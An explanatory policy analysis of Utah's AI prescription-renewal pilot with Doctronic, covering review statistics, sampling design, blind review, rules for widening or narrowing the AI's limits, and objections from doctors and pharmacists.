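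The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that in October the state launched further health pilots along with outside evaluators.

### What a later review can still do

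A doctor who checks a renewal before approving it can protect that patient. A review afterwards may still protect her if it happens quickly, because a doctor who spots a bad renewal the same evening can phone her before she has taken more than a tablet or two. By the time of a monthly review, she may have finished a 30-day supply. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals get no review.

Utah may write this difference into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the state's AI office posted in November 2026. Under the draft, "meaningful review" means that a licensed professional evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. The definition excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, letting the output go ahead unless a clinician objects,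 and reviews by clinicians with too many cases to judge each one. A system without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary state agreement such as Doctronic's.

Periodic review can find patterns that no single case reveals. Suppose 200 patients renew a blood pressure drug in English and 100 do so in Spanish. Of the English speakers, 24 report dizziness, but only one Spanish speaker does. Each answer looks normal to a doctor who approves one renewal at a time. Together, the answers suggest that the Spanish question is badly worded and that the AI has been renewing the drug for people who get dizzy from it. The company can then correct the question for later patients and contact the earlier ones.

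### How much 250 clean reviews prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the AI makes an error with probability p, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)^250. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

This gives p of about 1.2%. There is a shortcut for any large number of reviews n. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

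95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Reviews without an error | 95% upper bound | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | About 10% | An average drug class, if 250 patients cover all nine classes |
| 100 | 3% | Phase one of Utah's acne pilot |
| 250 | 1.2% | Phase one at Doctronic |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Phases one and two at Doctronic |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | A target for grave errors |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but the reviews have not shown that it is. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 1.2% error rate would mean 1,200 errors.

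The conflicting descriptions of the pilot matter because they imply different bounds on the error rate. Doctronic's list sorts the drugs into nine classes, and 250 patients spread evenly over them would leave about 28 for each. Doctors could then find no errors in blood thinners even if the error rate there were 10%. If each class had 250 reviews, the bound for each would be 1.2%. If doctors checked only 10% of the 1,000 patients in phase two, the two phases would total 350 reviews, and the bound would be nearly 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

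Utah's acne pilot uses smaller numbers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The AI in this pilot can start a treatment, but only with creams and other topical drugs, so its mistakes are likely to be less serious.

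The time needed to reach 30,000 reviews depends on how many people use the service. If the AI completes 600 renewals in nine months, a 10% sample contains about seven a month, and 30,000 reviews would take more than 370 years. At a million renewals a year, a 5% sample would reach 30,000 in about seven months, but by then the AI would have issued roughly 600,000 prescriptions.

The formula also assumes that doctors notice every error, but the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients missed most of the errors planted in them. If reviewers catch one error in three, 250 clean reviews support an upper bound of only 3.6% on the error rate. Utah's doctors also judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient did not mention a kidney disease, neither the AI nor the doctors could take it into account.

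Changing the software also weakens the earlier evidence. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 250 reviews would then partly reflect an older version of the system. Restarting the reviews after each change creates another problem. An AI with a 1% error rate has an 8% chance of getting through 250 reviews without an error. If the company makes ten changes that leave the error rate at 1% and reviews 250 new cases after each, the chance of at least one error-free run is 57%. Evaluators therefore need to count the failed runs as well.

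### Choosing which cases to review

Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a year and two of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 19% chance. In most years, the reviewers would find neither and might conclude that the system was safe.

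Reviewers can do better by concentrating on the renewals where a mistake would do most harm. If 400 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners and both dangerous ones are among them, a team that can review 500 cases could check all 400 and a random 100 of the rest, and would therefore review both. But two errors in 500 reviews is a rate of 0.4%, which is 20 times the true rate of 0.02%. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to weight the two groups differently, counting each blood thinner case once and each of the 100 random cases as 96.

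Reviewers also need to include cases that the AI did not escalate. An escalation works like an alert, so a doctor who reads only escalated cases can find false alarms but no misses. Out of 1,000 cases at Utah's reported rates, the AI would escalate 280, and doctors would consider about 87 of those escalations unnecessary. The AI would recommend renewal in the other 720, including about 22 cases where neither doctor accepted the renewal. A reviewer who saw only the escalated cases would have reason to make the AI escalate less, which might add to those 22. Under Doctronic's agreement, the monthly sample is supposed to cover all processed renewals, so it should include cases that the AI did not escalate.

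### Blind review

A doctor who sees that the AI recommended renewal may look for reasons to agree. In a blind review, the doctor decides from the patient's file before seeing the AI's decision. The files should include escalated cases as well as renewals, because a doctor who received only renewals could infer what the AI had decided. Some should be cases that another doctor has already judged, to measure how often doctors disagree with each other. The state found that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other. This finding would be stronger if the doctors had worked blind, but the published results do not show whether they did.

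Blind review takes longer because the doctor cannot simply confirm an answer. A company could use it for a few hundred cases and ordinary review for the rest. Doctors may prefer blind review because it could help protect them in malpractice cases. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which people judged a malpractice case against a radiologist. About 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

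### Widening and narrowing the limits

The results of a review should determine what the AI may do next.

| What reviewers find | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Errors concentrated in one drug or group of patients | Take that drug or group out of the operating domain |
| Renewals that the AI should have passed to a doctor | Change the escalation rule, search past renewals for the same fault and contact those patients |
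| A grave error with no known cause, or a rising error rate | Suspend automatic renewals or return to approval beforehand |
| Many unnecessary escalations, and very few misses in a large blind sample | Relax one rule for one class of drugs, then review all the renewals it affects |
| Enough clean reviews for the harm at stake | Review a smaller share |

Utah's May memorandum gives examples of the first two responses. It proposed removing flecainide. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and would refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any question. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

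Widening the limits takes much more evidence than narrowing them. One grave error can justify an immediate restriction. But showing that such errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews that find none, 12 times as many as phase one provides. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state has said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can move on. Setting pass marks in advance would make it harder for the state or Doctronic to explain away a disappointing result.

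The agreement also describes moving forward through the phases but not returning to an earlier one. The state can modify or end the pilot at any time, so it could order a return, but an automatic rule would be quicker. For example, a rule could return the affected drugs to full review after any substantial change to the AI.

### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board bases this on its members' experience and gives no figures, but the AI office's own memorandum supports the point. In it, the office concedes that a patient's history over time matters most in chronic disease, the pilot's main use, and that neither a Surescripts check nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures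 that history.

Pharmacists have a similar concern about what the AI can observe. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants lisinopril, but Doctronic's system cannot. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards also questioned particular drugs on the list, and the state proposed new limits in response to some of these concerns. The original list was riskier than its description in the memorandum suggests. The memorandum says the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it also proposes blood tests for patients taking apixaban or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

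Other critics object to the plan for later phases. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use on its own. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Both objections apply much less to phase one, where a doctor still approves each renewal.

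Supporters reply that patients miss doses when their prescriptions aren't renewed on time. Medical Economics quotes the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and faces a higher risk of stroke or heart attack. Withholding a renewal is not a safe fallback in such a case. The Utah Office of AI Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. The office also says that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, but admits that precise data are limited.

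The problem is large, but these figures don't show how much of it Doctronic can solve. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. In its update after three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

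Missed doses are also a better argument for a fast, cheap service than for removing the doctor from it. If a doctor reads the AI's notes and approves a renewal within hours, a patient who would otherwise wait three weeks still gets most of the benefit. For shorter delays, Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The case for phases two and three is stronger if doctors can't keep up with approvals as the service grows. To test that, the state could measure how long patients wait for approval in phase one, how many run out of medicine in the meantime and how often the doctor's check prevents a harmful renewal.
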